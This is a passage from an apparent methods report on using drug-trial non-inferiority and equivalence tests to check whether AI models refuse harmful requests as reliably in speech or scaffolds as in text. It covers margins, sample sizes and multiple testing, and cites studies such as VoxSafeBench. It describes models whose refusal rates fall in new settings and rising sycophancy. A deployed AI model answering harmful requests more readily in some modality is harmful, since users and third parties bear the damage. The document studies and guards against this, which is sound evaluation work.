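FDA's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Its maker compared it with an older drug, streptokinase. In earlier placebo trials, streptokinase had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 2.1 points. To be cautious, FDA used the lower bound as M1. It then decided that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. The trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of 1.05 points, and FDA approved reteplase.

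The 2.1 came from trials, but choosing half was a judgement. Drug companies had complained that FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and the final version contained no new definition, according to *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* in the trade publication Citeline. The European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI), in its *Comments on Draft FDA Guidance for Industry*, objected that the draft set different standards of proof for different trials. A drug tested against a placebo only has to have some effect, while one tested against an existing drug usually has to keep a set part of that drug's effect. FDA asks for more in the second case because seriously ill patients who take the new drug give up a treatment that works.

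### Preserving the effect of safety training

For refusals, M1 would be the increase in the refusal rate due to safety training. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmful typed requests without safety training and 90% with it. M1 is then 80 points. If the researchers follow the reteplase example and require the voice model to keep half of that effect, M2 is 40 points, and a voice model that refused only 55% of spoken requests could pass.

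Half of streptokinase's effect was about one death per 100 patients, but half of this model's effect is 40 harmful requests per 100. A margin of 4 points would require speech to keep 95% of the effect. The drug method gives no reason to choose 95%, so the researchers would still have to use their own judgement, to choose the fraction instead of the margin.

M1 is more useful as an upper limit on the margin. Suppose that on one topic the model refuses 86% of harmful requests without safety training and 90% with it, so M1 is 4 points. With a margin of 5 points, the voice model could pass on that topic even if its safety training had no effect on spoken requests, and a researcher who hadn't measured M1 wouldn't notice.

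AI developers can measure M1 more directly than drug companies can, because they can include a version of the model without safety training in the same experiment. A drug company has to assume that the existing drug still works as well as it did in the earlier trials, which FDA calls the constancy assumption. Outside researchers usually can't test a model without safety training, because companies rarely release that version. A version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse is a better equivalent of the placebo than one trained only to predict text, which may ramble instead of answering.

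The developer should test the version from before safety training on speech as well as text. Suppose that version refuses 10% of typed requests and 25% of spoken ones, because the judge counts "I can't hear the recording" as a refusal. The finished model refuses 90% and 85%, a gap of −5 points. But safety training raised the refusal rate by 80 points in text and only 60 in speech, a quarter less. If a later version recognizes speech better and no longer makes these accidental refusals, its refusal rate for speech could fall well below 85%.

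The FDA accepts a larger M2 when the new drug has an important advantage, such as better safety. A developer could similarly argue for a larger margin because speech helps people who find typing difficult. This argument is weaker for refusals, because a patient who takes a less effective drug also gets its advantage, while a harmful answer often hurts someone other than the user.

A harmful answer is in some ways more like a drug's side effect than a lost benefit, and FDA's guidance doesn't cover drug safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) does cover it. For safety comparisons, it recommends basing the margin on a clinical justification, such as an acceptable increase in risk.

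### Counting the extra harmful answers

For a voice model, the increase in risk is the number of extra harmful answers that users would receive:

extra harmful answers = spoken requests × share that are harmful × fall in refusal rate × share of lost refusals that become harmful answers

Suppose people make 10 million spoken requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, for a total of 1,000 harmful requests a day. If every lost refusal becomes a harmful answer, a gap of −5 points means 50 extra harmful answers a day, or about 18,000 a year. If the developer decides to accept at most 20 extra harmful answers a day, the margin is 2 points.

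This calculation shows what a percentage means in practice. People who would agree to a margin of 5 points may hesitate over 18,000 harmful answers. It also lets the developer set different limits for different harms. For example, a developer might accept 20 insults a day but not 20 sets of instructions for a bomb.

The margin depends heavily on the share of requests that are harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful instead of one in 10,000, the margin in the example falls from 2 points to 0.2. A developer can estimate this share from its own records, but outside researchers generally have to guess. The requests in a benchmark may also be easier or harder to refuse than the ones users make.

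Another problem is that the margin depends on how many users the product has. A company with a tenth of the users could allow a gap ten times as large for the same model, and a model that passed in January could fail in June because it had gained users. A developer should therefore use the number of users it expects to have later, not the number at launch.

### Ordinary variation between runs

A model's refusal rate can change a little when researchers repeat a test or reword an instruction. Some researchers may want to set the margin at the size of these changes. If the refusal rate for typed requests differs by 1 percentage point between two identical runs, it seems unreasonable to require the rate for spoken requests to stay within half a point of the rate for typed ones.

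Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of variation in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, which tested models that sorted social media posts by emotion. Among the models tested without task-specific training, the best had scores with a standard deviation of about 1 point across prompts. They treated differences of less than 2 points as negligible.

But the size of the random variation has no bearing on how much harm is acceptable. Random changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out over many requests, while a lower refusal rate for speech adds harmful answers every day. Basing the margin on random variation also gives the most erratic models the widest margins. In Wang and colleagues' tests, results varied far more between runs at a high temperature than at zero, so the same model could get a margin several points wider just because it was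 tested at a high temperature.

Ordinary variation is still worth measuring when planning the number of runs, because a margin much smaller than the variation takes many runs to test. Needing more runs does not justify accepting a larger gap.

### A margin based on a decision

Researchers can also base the margin on the smallest difference that would lead someone to act, for example by delaying a release or adding a filter. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) chose a margin of 2 points because he considered it the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. He noted that it was also smaller than the spread between models on every benchmark he used.

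This approach connects the margin to the purpose of the test. If nobody would change anything because of a 1-point gap, there is little reason to spend money ruling one out. However, the margin then depends on who makes the decision. A company determined to launch its voice model could honestly report that no gap below 20 points would change its plans. The method is more convincing if the team writes down beforehand what it would do at gaps of −1, −3 and −5 points, and if someone with no stake in the launch agrees.

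Gringras tested only text, but his question was similar to the one about speech: whether a model is as safe in a new setting as in the one where developers usually test it. The new settings were scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to complete a task. He used six models and three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator.
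- The multi-agent scaffold adds a second copy of the model, which criticises the first answer before the model revises it.
- Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and then combines the answers.

The models answered the same questions directly and through each scaffold. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), agreeing with users to please them (sycophancy), and refusing harmful but not harmless requests (XSTest combined with OR-Bench). After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers. He had publicly registered the 2-point margin before collecting them, and listed 1, 3 and 5 points as sensitivity margins to check whether the conclusion depends on the exact choice.

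Across all four benchmarks, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time without a scaffold. ReAct lowered this by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval of −1.19 to −0.30. The fall was statistically significant (p = 0.017 after correction for multiple tests), but the rates with and without ReAct were also equivalent within a margin of 2 points. Gringras reported both findings and described the effect as practically negligible. The multi-agent scaffold had almost the same result, with an interval of −1.37 to −0.28. Both scaffolds would have failed the equivalence test at a margin of 1 point and passed it at 3 or 5.

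Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, so it fails at all four margins. Part of this drop may come from the test itself, because splitting the questions often removed the multiple-choice options from the parts the model answered. Gringras also expressed the drops as the average number of questions per extra unsafe answer, which was 14 for map-reduce and 133 for ReAct. At the 2-point margin, the number would be 50.

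The results for the individual benchmarks are much less reassuring. The table shows the change in the share of safe answers, in percentage points, with 90% intervals. Results in bold are equivalent within 2 points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | **−0.21 (−0.72 to +0.31)** | −7.55 (−8.58 to −6.48) | −8.31 (−9.16 to −7.52) |
| Sycophancy | **+0.28 (−1.13 to +1.70)** | +2.06 (+0.85 to +3.31) | +0.24 (−1.54 to +2.07) |
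| TruthfulQA | **+0.63 (−0.06 to +1.29)** | +4.13 (+3.20 to +5.12) | −19.35 (−20.54 to −18.14) |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 (−6.39 to −4.13) | **−0.48 (−1.24 to +0.28)** | +6.68 (+5.04 to +8.35) |

Only 4 of the 12 comparisons are equivalent at the 2-point margin Gringras chose. With the same intervals, 1 would be equivalent at a margin of 1 point and 5 at 3 points. Even a margin of 5 points would show equivalence for only 6 of the 12.

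### Averages and severe harms

The multi-agent scaffold passed overall despite lowering the BBQ score by 7.55 points, because improvements on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of the fall. ReAct passed overall despite lowering the score by 5.24 points on the combined XSTest and OR-Bench benchmark, the only one of the four that measures refusals. Averaging across models can also hide large changes. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.24 points, which would have counted as "equivalent" with a 3-point margin, but Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

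The same thing can happen with speech. Suppose a test covers ten topics with equal numbers of requests. The model refuses spoken and typed requests equally often on nine topics, but on the tenth, weapons, it refuses spoken requests 20 percentage points less often. The average gap is −2 points, so with enough requests the model would pass at a margin of 3. If researchers set a separate margin for each topic, they should define the topics in advance, since merging weapons with a larger, safer topic would hide the gap again.

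The margin should be smaller for more severe harms. A developer might accept a gap of 5 points for requests to write spam, because each extra answer does little damage. If one extra answer could help someone make a nerve agent, the margin should be close to zero. Showing that the gap is within such a small margin would take a huge number of prompts. For these requests, it may be better to set a maximum unsafe-answer rate for speech, which would also identify a model that is equally dangerous in speech and text.

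### Absolute and relative margins

A margin of 2 points also allows a larger relative increase in unsafe answers for some models than for others, which is one reason Gringras reported each benchmark separately. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to every request it doesn't refuse. If its refusal rate falls from 98% in text to 96% in speech, unsafe answers double, from 2% to 4%. If the rate falls from 70% to 68%, unsafe answers rise from 30% to 32%, an increase of about 7%.

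Researchers can instead set a relative margin, for example by allowing an unsafe-answer rate in speech of up to 1.5 times the rate in text. The table compares the highest unsafe-answer rates that the two kinds of margin would allow in speech.

| Unsafe answers in text | Limit with an absolute margin of 2 points | Limit with a relative margin of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.15% |
| 2% | 4% | 3% |
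| 30% | 32% | 45% |

For the safest model, the absolute margin would allow 21 times as many unsafe answers in speech as in text. For the least safe model, the relative margin would allow another 15 unsafe answers per 100 requests. Requiring a model to meet both margins avoids these extremes, but the relative margin becomes impractical when unsafe answers are very rare. With 1,000 requests and a text rate of 0.1%, one extra unsafe answer would double the rate.

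The FDA notes that antibiotic trials typically use absolute margins, while trials of heart drugs typically use a fraction of the reduction in risk. For antibiotics in the 1990s, US regulators usually allowed a margin of 20 percentage points when the better drug worked in 70 to 79% of cases, and a smaller margin when it worked more often. Researchers could set margins for refusals in similar steps, with a narrower margin for models that refuse almost all harmful requests in text.

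Another advantage of relative measures is that they tend to be more stable when the underlying rates differ between groups of patients. The same can be true of easy and hard prompts. In the earlier example, adding 900 blatant requests to the 100 that tested the model's judgement shrank the gap from −30 points to −3. But if every unrefused request got a harmful answer, speech had four times as many unsafe answers as text both with the blatant requests (4% against 1%) and without them (40% against 10%).

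### Why the margin has to come first

Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the confidence interval lose the usual guarantee that a model with an unacceptable gap has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. If they pick 4 points because the interval reaches −3.6, they could have picked 6 if it had reached −5.6. The EMA "strongly discouraged" later changes to a margin because it is difficult to show convincingly that the data didn't influence them, a difficulty that honest researchers also face.

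Publicly registering the margin before collecting data, as Gringras did, is the best protection. Piccolo and colleagues had less protection because, as they disclosed, they wrote their analysis plan after they knew every system's average score, though before they had tested any comparison. Their 2-point margin doesn't seem to have been chosen to produce a pass, since their main comparison failed to show equivalence with it.

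A limit set in advance also has to be compared with the confidence interval, not just the observed difference. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of language models to make harmful uses of software tools more or less common. They rejected any setting that lowered accuracy on legitimate tasks by more than 5 points in a preliminary test. They described this as a selection rule, and it was a sensible one, but it wasn't a non-inferiority test because an observed drop of 4 points could come from a true drop of 7.

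Bonás and colleagues also compared two ways of working out how to alter the models. The effects differed by at most 1.8 points, but the researchers concluded that their main comparisons showed neither that one method was better nor that the two were equivalent.

### The smallest margin the data support

Researchers who can't justify a margin can report the smallest one at which their result would pass. For a non-inferiority test, that margin is just beyond the lower end of the confidence interval. In the earlier invented datasets, both with a gap of −2 points, it is about 3.6 points with 1,000 requests and 5.7 points with 200. For an equivalence test, it is just beyond whichever end of the interval is further from zero.

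Piccolo and colleagues compared models that had no task-specific training with smaller models trained on labelled examples from each dataset. The best models without this training scored about 1 point lower on average. The data didn't show equivalence within a 2-point margin, so they reported that they couldn't exclude a gap of 4 to 5 points. This is more useful than reporting "no significant difference", because a reader who needs the gap to be below 3 points can see that the study doesn't show that it is.

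With more data, the bound can be very tight. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal computation. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the models had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. An equivalence test showed that any advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points. A model trained to report such changes scored close to 1, which showed that the test could detect the ability if it existed. Ferrara presented the bound as a limit on the size of the effect, rather than just a failure to find one.

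Reporting the smallest supported margin doesn't settle whether a gap of that size is acceptable. That margin also depends on both the size of the observed gap and the precision of the study. A margin of 5.7 points could come from a small study with an observed gap of −2, or from a large study with an observed gap of −5. The model in the large study is probably worse, so researchers need to publish the gap and the whole interval as well. A regulator that had already decided on a margin of 3 points could then apply it fairly, but a company that picked 6 points after reading the result could not.

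### Drift across versions

Even a well-chosen margin can allow a large loss of safety if researchers apply it repeatedly. Suppose a voice model refuses 92% of harmful spoken requests, and each new version has to be non-inferior to the last with a margin of 5 percentage points. If the refusal rate drops 3 points with each version, every version can still pass if the test includes enough requests. After five updates, the refusal rate is 77%. Statisticians call this problem biocreep in drug trials, where it occurs when each new drug is slightly weaker than the last and then becomes the standard for the next.

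Comparing speech with text doesn't prevent a model's safety from declining across versions. The first version might refuse 95% of harmful requests in text and 92% in speech, and the sixth 80% and 77%. The refusal rate is 3 percentage points lower for speech both times, although the model has become much less safe in both forms.

A developer can limit the total loss by comparing each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. For example, the developer could reject any version that scores more than 5 points below the first. If safety improves, the reference should move up to the best version so far. The EMA similarly recommends that drug trials of relative efficacy or risk should usually use the best available treatment as the comparator.

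The fixed reference becomes harder to use as it ages. The old model may no longer be available, and a new judge may score answers more strictly than the old one did, so the developer should keep the old model's answers and have the current judge rescore them. The old prompts can also end up in the training data of later models, which would then refuse those prompts reliably without being safer in general. The developer should therefore keep some of the prompts private. When it adds new prompts, it should run them on the reference model while that model is still available.

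## Sample size, repeated voices and rare failures

Once researchers have chosen a margin, they can calculate how many prompts they need. With too few, even a model that handles speech and text equally well will usually fail a non-inferiority test.

A test with few requests can reliably detect only large changes in how often a model refuses. In one test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used 35 harmful requests to check whether further training had changed a model. The original model refused 87.1% of them, and a version trained further on correct medical advice refused 78.6%. This 8.5-point drop could have been chance, since a test with 35 requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. The smallest detectable change is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests, so if 35 requests are enough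 to detect a 14.7-point change, detecting a 2-point change takes about 1,900.

### The formula for a paired test

For a paired non-inferiority test, the approximate number of prompts is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (D − Δ²) ÷ (M + Δ)²

- z₁ depends on the accepted risk of passing a model whose gap is exactly at the margin. It is 1.96 for a one-sided risk of 2.5%.
- z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance that a model with the expected gap will pass. It is 1.28 for 90%.
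- D is the expected share of discordant pairs, meaning prompts that the model refuses in only one of the two forms.
- Δ is the expected true gap, speech minus text, and M is the margin. Both are fractions, so 2 points is 0.02.

The term D − Δ² is the variance of the paired scores, and M + Δ is the distance between the expected gap and the margin. Because the formula squares this distance, halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. The table assumes 6% discordant pairs, a one-sided risk of 2.5% and 90% power.

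| Margin | True gap | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 | 250 |
| 2 points | 0 | 1,580 |
| 2 points | −1 point | 6,300 |
| 2 points | +1 point | 700 |

Researchers who choose a sample size by assuming no gap between speech and text risk failing a model whose gap is acceptable. For example, with 1,580 prompts and a 2-point margin, a model that is truly 1 point worse in speech has only about a 37% chance of passing.

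D, the share of discordant pairs, is the hardest number to guess. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, a paper on medical tests, gives limits for it. D can't be smaller than the difference between the two refusal rates. Its upper limit is the value it would have if the results in speech and text were unrelated, which is 9.5% when the model refuses 95% of requests in both. A pilot study can narrow this range. Researchers can also count the discordant pairs partway through the main study, without looking at how many were refused only in speech and how many only in text, and add prompts if there are more pairs than they expected. With 9% discordant pairs instead of 6%, a study using the 2-point margin needs about 2,360 prompts.

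Other formulas give somewhat different sample sizes. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, a protocol for a dental trial, adds the margin to the share of discordant pairs, which raises the requirement from 1,580 prompts to about 2,100. The larger number is safer if the researchers can test that many prompts. They can also simulate the study many times and count how often it passes. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers power simulations for paired results.

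All these figures assume correct labels, and correcting for a judge's errors widens the interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference, which also relies on a random sample labelled by people. In his simulations, a moderately accurate judge made the human labels as informative as about 1.5 times as many, which is useful but far from enough to replace them.

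### Do equivalence tests need smaller samples?

If researchers used different prompts for speech and text, they would need about 2,500 prompts in each arm, or 5,000 in total, to test for a 2-point margin when the model refuses 95% of prompts in both. The paired design needs 1,580 prompts, each tested once in speech and once in text. If the model's results in speech and text were unrelated, the paired design would also need 2,500 prompts.

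Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, audited models that identify cancer cases from pathology reports. They wrote that equivalence trials typically need smaller samples than trials designed to find a difference, and that this is arguably their most important advantage for an audit, because experts have to review each report by hand.

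The calculations above don't support this. With 6% discordant pairs, a test with 90% power to detect a 2-point difference needs about 1,570 prompts, almost the same as the 1,580 for non-inferiority with a 2-point margin. An equivalence test with a 2.5% risk on each side needs about 1,950, because both ends of the interval have to lie within the margin. Sample size depends most on how large a difference the test has to detect or rule out. In drug trials, the margin is usually smaller than the effect that a placebo trial looks for, so equivalence and non-inferiority trials tend to be larger. If the margin is half of that effect, the trial needs roughly four times as many patients.

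Gondara and colleagues' own calculation shows no saving either. They assumed 98% accuracy, a 2-point margin and 97.5% power, which gave 1,506 reports. Their formula is the usual one for detecting a difference between two separate groups, so a trial designed to find a 2-point difference would also have needed 1,506. But the experts and the models judged the same reports. If exactly one of the two was right on 2% of them, a paired calculation would give about 770, which could have halved the experts' work.

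An unpaired test can also leave a fairly large study inconclusive. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, compared conditions with 530 results each, from five models on 106 teaching scenarios. All 15 comparisons showed equivalence within 10 points, but only 3 did within 5. If every condition used the same scenarios, a paired test would probably have given narrower intervals.

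### Why ten recordings are not ten observations

Researchers often have several voices read each prompt. With 500 prompts and ten voices, they get 5,000 clips. But if a model refuses a blatant request for bomb instructions in one voice, it will probably refuse it in the other nine, so the extra clips add little information.

The intraclass correlation measures how similar the results for one prompt are. It is 0 if clips of the same prompt are no more alike than clips of different prompts, and 1 if they always give the same result. The number of independent observations that would carry as much information is:

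effective number = clips ÷ (1 + (clips per prompt − 1) × intraclass correlation)

If 500 prompts are each recorded in ten voices, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6 across voices, the 5,000 clips give about as much information as 5,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 780, independent observations. Using a hundred voices would produce 50,000 clips but raise this effective sample size only to about 830. Recording 1,000 prompts in five voices each would also take 5,000 clips, but would raise it to about 1,470.

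When researchers compare speech with text, the correlation that matters is the one between the speech-minus-text differences. All ten clips of a prompt share the same typed request, so if they ran that request only once and the model happened to answer it, that one result affects all ten differences.

Treating the 5,000 clips as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of 2.5. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found errors of similar size in real tests of language models. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping. For 250 mathematics questions, each asked in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large, so the 2,500 versions carried about as much information as 700 independent questions. In another reading test the ratio was only 1.1. Researchers therefore have to measure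 the correlation in their own data.

One way to account for multiple recordings of the same prompt is to resample by prompt. The researcher draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps every recording and typed answer for each. They calculate the gap between speech and text, repeat the process 10,000 times, and use the range containing the middle 95% of the gaps as the confidence interval. Kaplan used this method for questions that each had six paraphrases.

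Resampling by prompt suits a claim about the particular voices in the test. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of voices, because every resample contains the same ten. If the claim is about speakers in general, researchers can use a model with random effects for both prompts and voices:

log-odds of refusal = baseline + speech effect + prompt effect + voice effect

The log-odds of refusal is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of refusal and the chance of no refusal. The prompt and voice effects are called "random" because researchers model them as draws from larger populations. The voice effect applies only to speech. Researchers usually need another random effect because speech may change the result more for some prompts than for others.

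This model needs enough voices, preferably 20 or more, to estimate how much voices vary. It can also be unstable when the AI being tested refuses almost everything. It gives the speech effect in log-odds, which researchers must convert to percentage points before comparing it with the margin.

The number of voices can limit a study however many prompts it has. Suppose the true gap is zero on average but varies between voices with a standard deviation of 3 points. With ten voices, this variation alone adds a standard error of 0.95 points. Even with unlimited prompts, the model would have only about a 56% chance of passing at a 2-point margin. Raising the chance to 90% would take at least 24 voices.

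### Repeated answers to the same prompt

At most temperatures, a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Miller splits the variance of a paired comparison into a part that comes from the prompts and a part that comes from this randomness. Running each prompt several times reduces only the second part. In the example with 6% discordant pairs, suppose the prompts account for a third of the variance and the random answers for the rest. The approximate requirements at a 2-point margin are:

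| Answers per prompt in each form | Prompts | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,580 | 3,160 |
| 5 | 740 | 7,400 |
| 20 | 580 | 23,200 |

Collecting several answers to each prompt is therefore worthwhile when new prompts take a lot of work to produce, for example because people have to record them. With synthetic speech, adding new prompts is usually easier. In either case, the researcher should average the answers to each prompt before calculating the standard error, because several answers to one prompt, like several recordings of it, are not independent.

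Some researchers are interested only in a fixed list of prompts. For example, a developer might want to check that an update has not changed how a model handles 200 known dangerous requests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that such a test only needs to account for the randomness in the answers. The result then applies to those 200 requests, not to harmful requests in general.

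Lowering the temperature also reduces randomness, but Miller advises against doing so for that purpose. A model that refuses a request 60% of the time at its normal setting may refuse it every time at a temperature of zero. The test would then miss harmful answers that users could get by asking again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a harmful answer, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one.

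Researchers can also use repeated answers to check the whole procedure. Kaplan ran every version of his models twice and compared each version with itself, where the true difference is zero. On questions about whether a model seeks more power or resources than it needs, 2 of 40 confidence intervals excluded zero, which is what chance would produce. In a speech study, researchers can run the typed prompts twice and compare the results. If the confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero more often than chance would explain, they are too narrow.

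### Keeping the pairs linked

Researchers can run a paired analysis only if they can match each spoken result with the typed result for the same prompt. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether encouraging models to reason at greater length helped them solve puzzles, and found gains of only 0.6 to 1.2 points. They had up to 5,000 results for each model and condition but had not linked the results across conditions, so they couldn't run McNemar's test or any other paired test.

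Guo and colleagues instead based their equivalence test on the average scores from three runs per condition. The temperature was zero, so the runs differed only because of small variations in the computing system, and the three averages give little information about how the result would change with new puzzles. They acknowledged this and called their finding of equivalence "suggestive". They could have run a paired test without collecting more answers from the models by storing the puzzle number with each result.

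*When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control, compared a fast and a slow version of a control method on matched attempts. It kept the attempts paired in its analysis, using a paired equivalence test with a 3-point margin. For speech, each row of data should contain the prompt number, form, voice, language, run number, model version, full answer and its label.

### When failures are rare

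If a model refuses nearly everything, there may be too few discordant pairs for the usual standard error to be reliable. Resampling by prompt doesn't help, because with no discordant pairs, every resample gives a gap of zero.

A score interval avoids this. It includes every gap that a test would not reject, with the standard error for each gap calculated as if that gap were the true one. For 200 prompts with no discordant pairs, the 95% interval runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points. Exact intervals calculate the probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve, and they tend to be wider.

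The Bonett–Price interval is simpler. The researcher adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the total number of prompts, then uses the usual formula. In the same example, the interval is −1.4 to +1.4 points. Arawjo simulated small evaluations and recommends this interval for paired yes-or-no results with 15 to 100 items. None of the resampling methods he tested on such results produced 95% intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time, even with 100 items. Kaplan's intervals for 35 harmful requests came from resampling, so they could be too narrow. However, none of the 40 comparisons of a version with itself gave a false alarm on those requests.

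The exact version of McNemar's test has the opposite weakness. If the model refuses five requests only in text and none only in speech, the exact p-value is 0.063. The mid-p variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives 0.031. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact test needs considerably more pairs to reach the same power, while mid-p performs almost as well as the ordinary large-sample version.

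For the most serious harms, researchers may care more about the unsafe-answer rate in speech than about the gap. The rule of three gives a quick limit when they observe no failures:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of independent trials

With no harmful answers in 300 trials, the true rate could still be about 1%, because a model with a 1% rate has about a 5% chance of producing none. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs in those 3,000, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 0.16%. The trials must be independent, so 30 prompts each spoken in ten voices don't count as 300 trials.

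### Testing many models, languages and topics

Testing eight models in five languages on six kinds of harm produces 240 comparisons. If every true gap were exactly at the margin, about six comparisons would pass a non-inferiority test at the 2.5% level by chance. If there were no true gaps, about 12 difference tests would be significant at the 5% level. A study that reports only its most striking result can therefore wrongly rule out a meaningful gap or report one that doesn't exist.

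*evalci* adjusts for every comparison the researcher runs, including any they might prefer to leave out, using either Holm's method or the Benjamini–Hochberg method. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding. It compares the smallest p-value with the significance level divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with the level divided by one less than that number, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. Holm's method is better for a public claim that a model is safe in a particular language. Benjamini–Hochberg is often enough for a developer who wants a list of possible weak spots to retest.

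*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a practical compromise on correcting for multiple tests. Each preregistered question normally has one main outcome, which needs no correction, and Holm's method applies within groups of related secondary tests. The paper leaves equivalence tests uncorrected, partly on the ground that correcting them would be lenient in the wrong direction. That reasoning is doubtful for separate claims about subgroups, because a correction makes each equivalence test harder to pass and omitting it is therefore more lenient.

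The number of prompts in each subgroup is often a bigger problem than the correction. If researchers divide 1,580 prompts equally among six kinds of harm, each kind has about 263 prompts, enough for a margin of about 5 points. A 2-point margin for each kind would take about 9,500 prompts in total. Even then, a model with no gap between speech and text would have only about a 53% chance of passing all six tests, if the tests are independent.

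Comparing subgroups also needs its own test. If the gap is −4 points and significant in English, but −2 points and not significant in French, the researchers have not shown that the languages differ. They need a confidence interval for the difference between the two gaps. If the French prompts are translations of the English ones, the researchers need to resample each prompt together with its translation.

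### What to fix before collecting data

Kaplan used 5 points as a reference for equivalence, but disclosed that he had not fixed it before taking the measurements. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does not count a result as equivalence if the margin came from the data. To claim non-inferiority or equivalence, researchers should publicly register a protocol that fixes:

- the claim, the main outcome, the test and its error rate
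- the margins for harmful and harmless requests, with reasons
- the source, number, topics and languages of the prompts
- the voices, which prompts each one reads, and any filter on the recordings
- the model version, system prompt, temperature and provider's filters
- the number of answers per prompt in each form
- the labels, including those for comprehension failures, blocked requests and empty answers
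- the judge, and the number of answers that people will label
- the expected gap, share of discordant pairs and power, and any rule for adding prompts
- the method for the confidence interval, the unit for resampling, and the method to use if discordant pairs are rare
- the subgroups, and the correction for separate claims about them
- the weaker condition that will show whether the test can detect a difference
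- the rules for excluding prompts and repeating failed runs
- the prompt-level results that the researchers will publish

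## What published comparisons show

Few published comparisons of speech and text follow a protocol this complete. None of the studies below was designed to test non-inferiority, and most do not report the paired results that such a test needs. Their results can still be compared with margins of 2 and 5 points, though this sometimes requires assuming a value for a missing number.

### Matched requests in VoxSafeBench

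VoxSafeBench comes closest to a fixed-words comparison. Wang and colleagues took plainly harmful requests from earlier benchmarks and sorted them into 20 categories, from violence and cybercrime to hazardous medical or legal advice. They tested each request as text and as clean and varied synthetic speech, in English or Chinese. The language model DeepSeek-V3 classified each answer as a refusal or not.

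Seven of the eight model versions also accepted text alone. The table gives their refusal rates for text, in percent, and the gaps (speech minus text) in percentage points. "Reasoning" marks versions that reason step by step before answering.

| Model | English text | Gap, clean | Gap, varied | Chinese text | Gap, clean | Gap, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | −0.9 | −1.2 | 97.9 | −1.6 | −2.1 |
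| Mimo-Audio | 93.3 | +1.0 | +0.6 | 93.3 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Mimo-Audio, reasoning | 94.4 | +0.9 | +0.8 | 96.7 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 98.3 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 98.6 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 98.7 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | +2.9 | +2.2 | 89.1 | −1.0 | −4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | +9.6 | +9.8 | 90.5 | +3.0 | +0.5 |

For the five open versions, every gap between text and clean speech was smaller than 2 percentage points. Gemini-3-Pro changed the most, refusing 82.5% of the English requests as text and 92.1% as clean speech.

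Wang and colleagues published no confidence intervals and no counts of discordant pairs. They gave a single total of 8,708 items for both languages and two tasks, answering the request and judging whether the content is unsafe. If a quarter of those items were English requests scored for refusal, there were about 2,180. Without the pair counts, a cautious estimate of the confidence interval assumes that a model's results in speech and text were unrelated, since pairing usually makes the interval narrower.

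On those assumptions, Gemini-3-Pro's English gap has a 95% interval of +7.6 to +11.6 points. Speech is non-inferior to text at both margins but not equivalent at either, because the whole interval lies above +5. About 400 requests would be enough to reach the same conclusion, so it doesn't depend much on the assumed number.

The gap may be due more to an unusual text result than to any benefit of speech. The model's five other refusal rates, for Chinese text and the four kinds of speech, are all between 90.5% and 93.5%. The text result may be unusual because some requests are for medical, financial or legal advice, and models differ in which of these they are meant to refuse. Wang and colleagues did not publish refusal rates by category, so readers can't check this.

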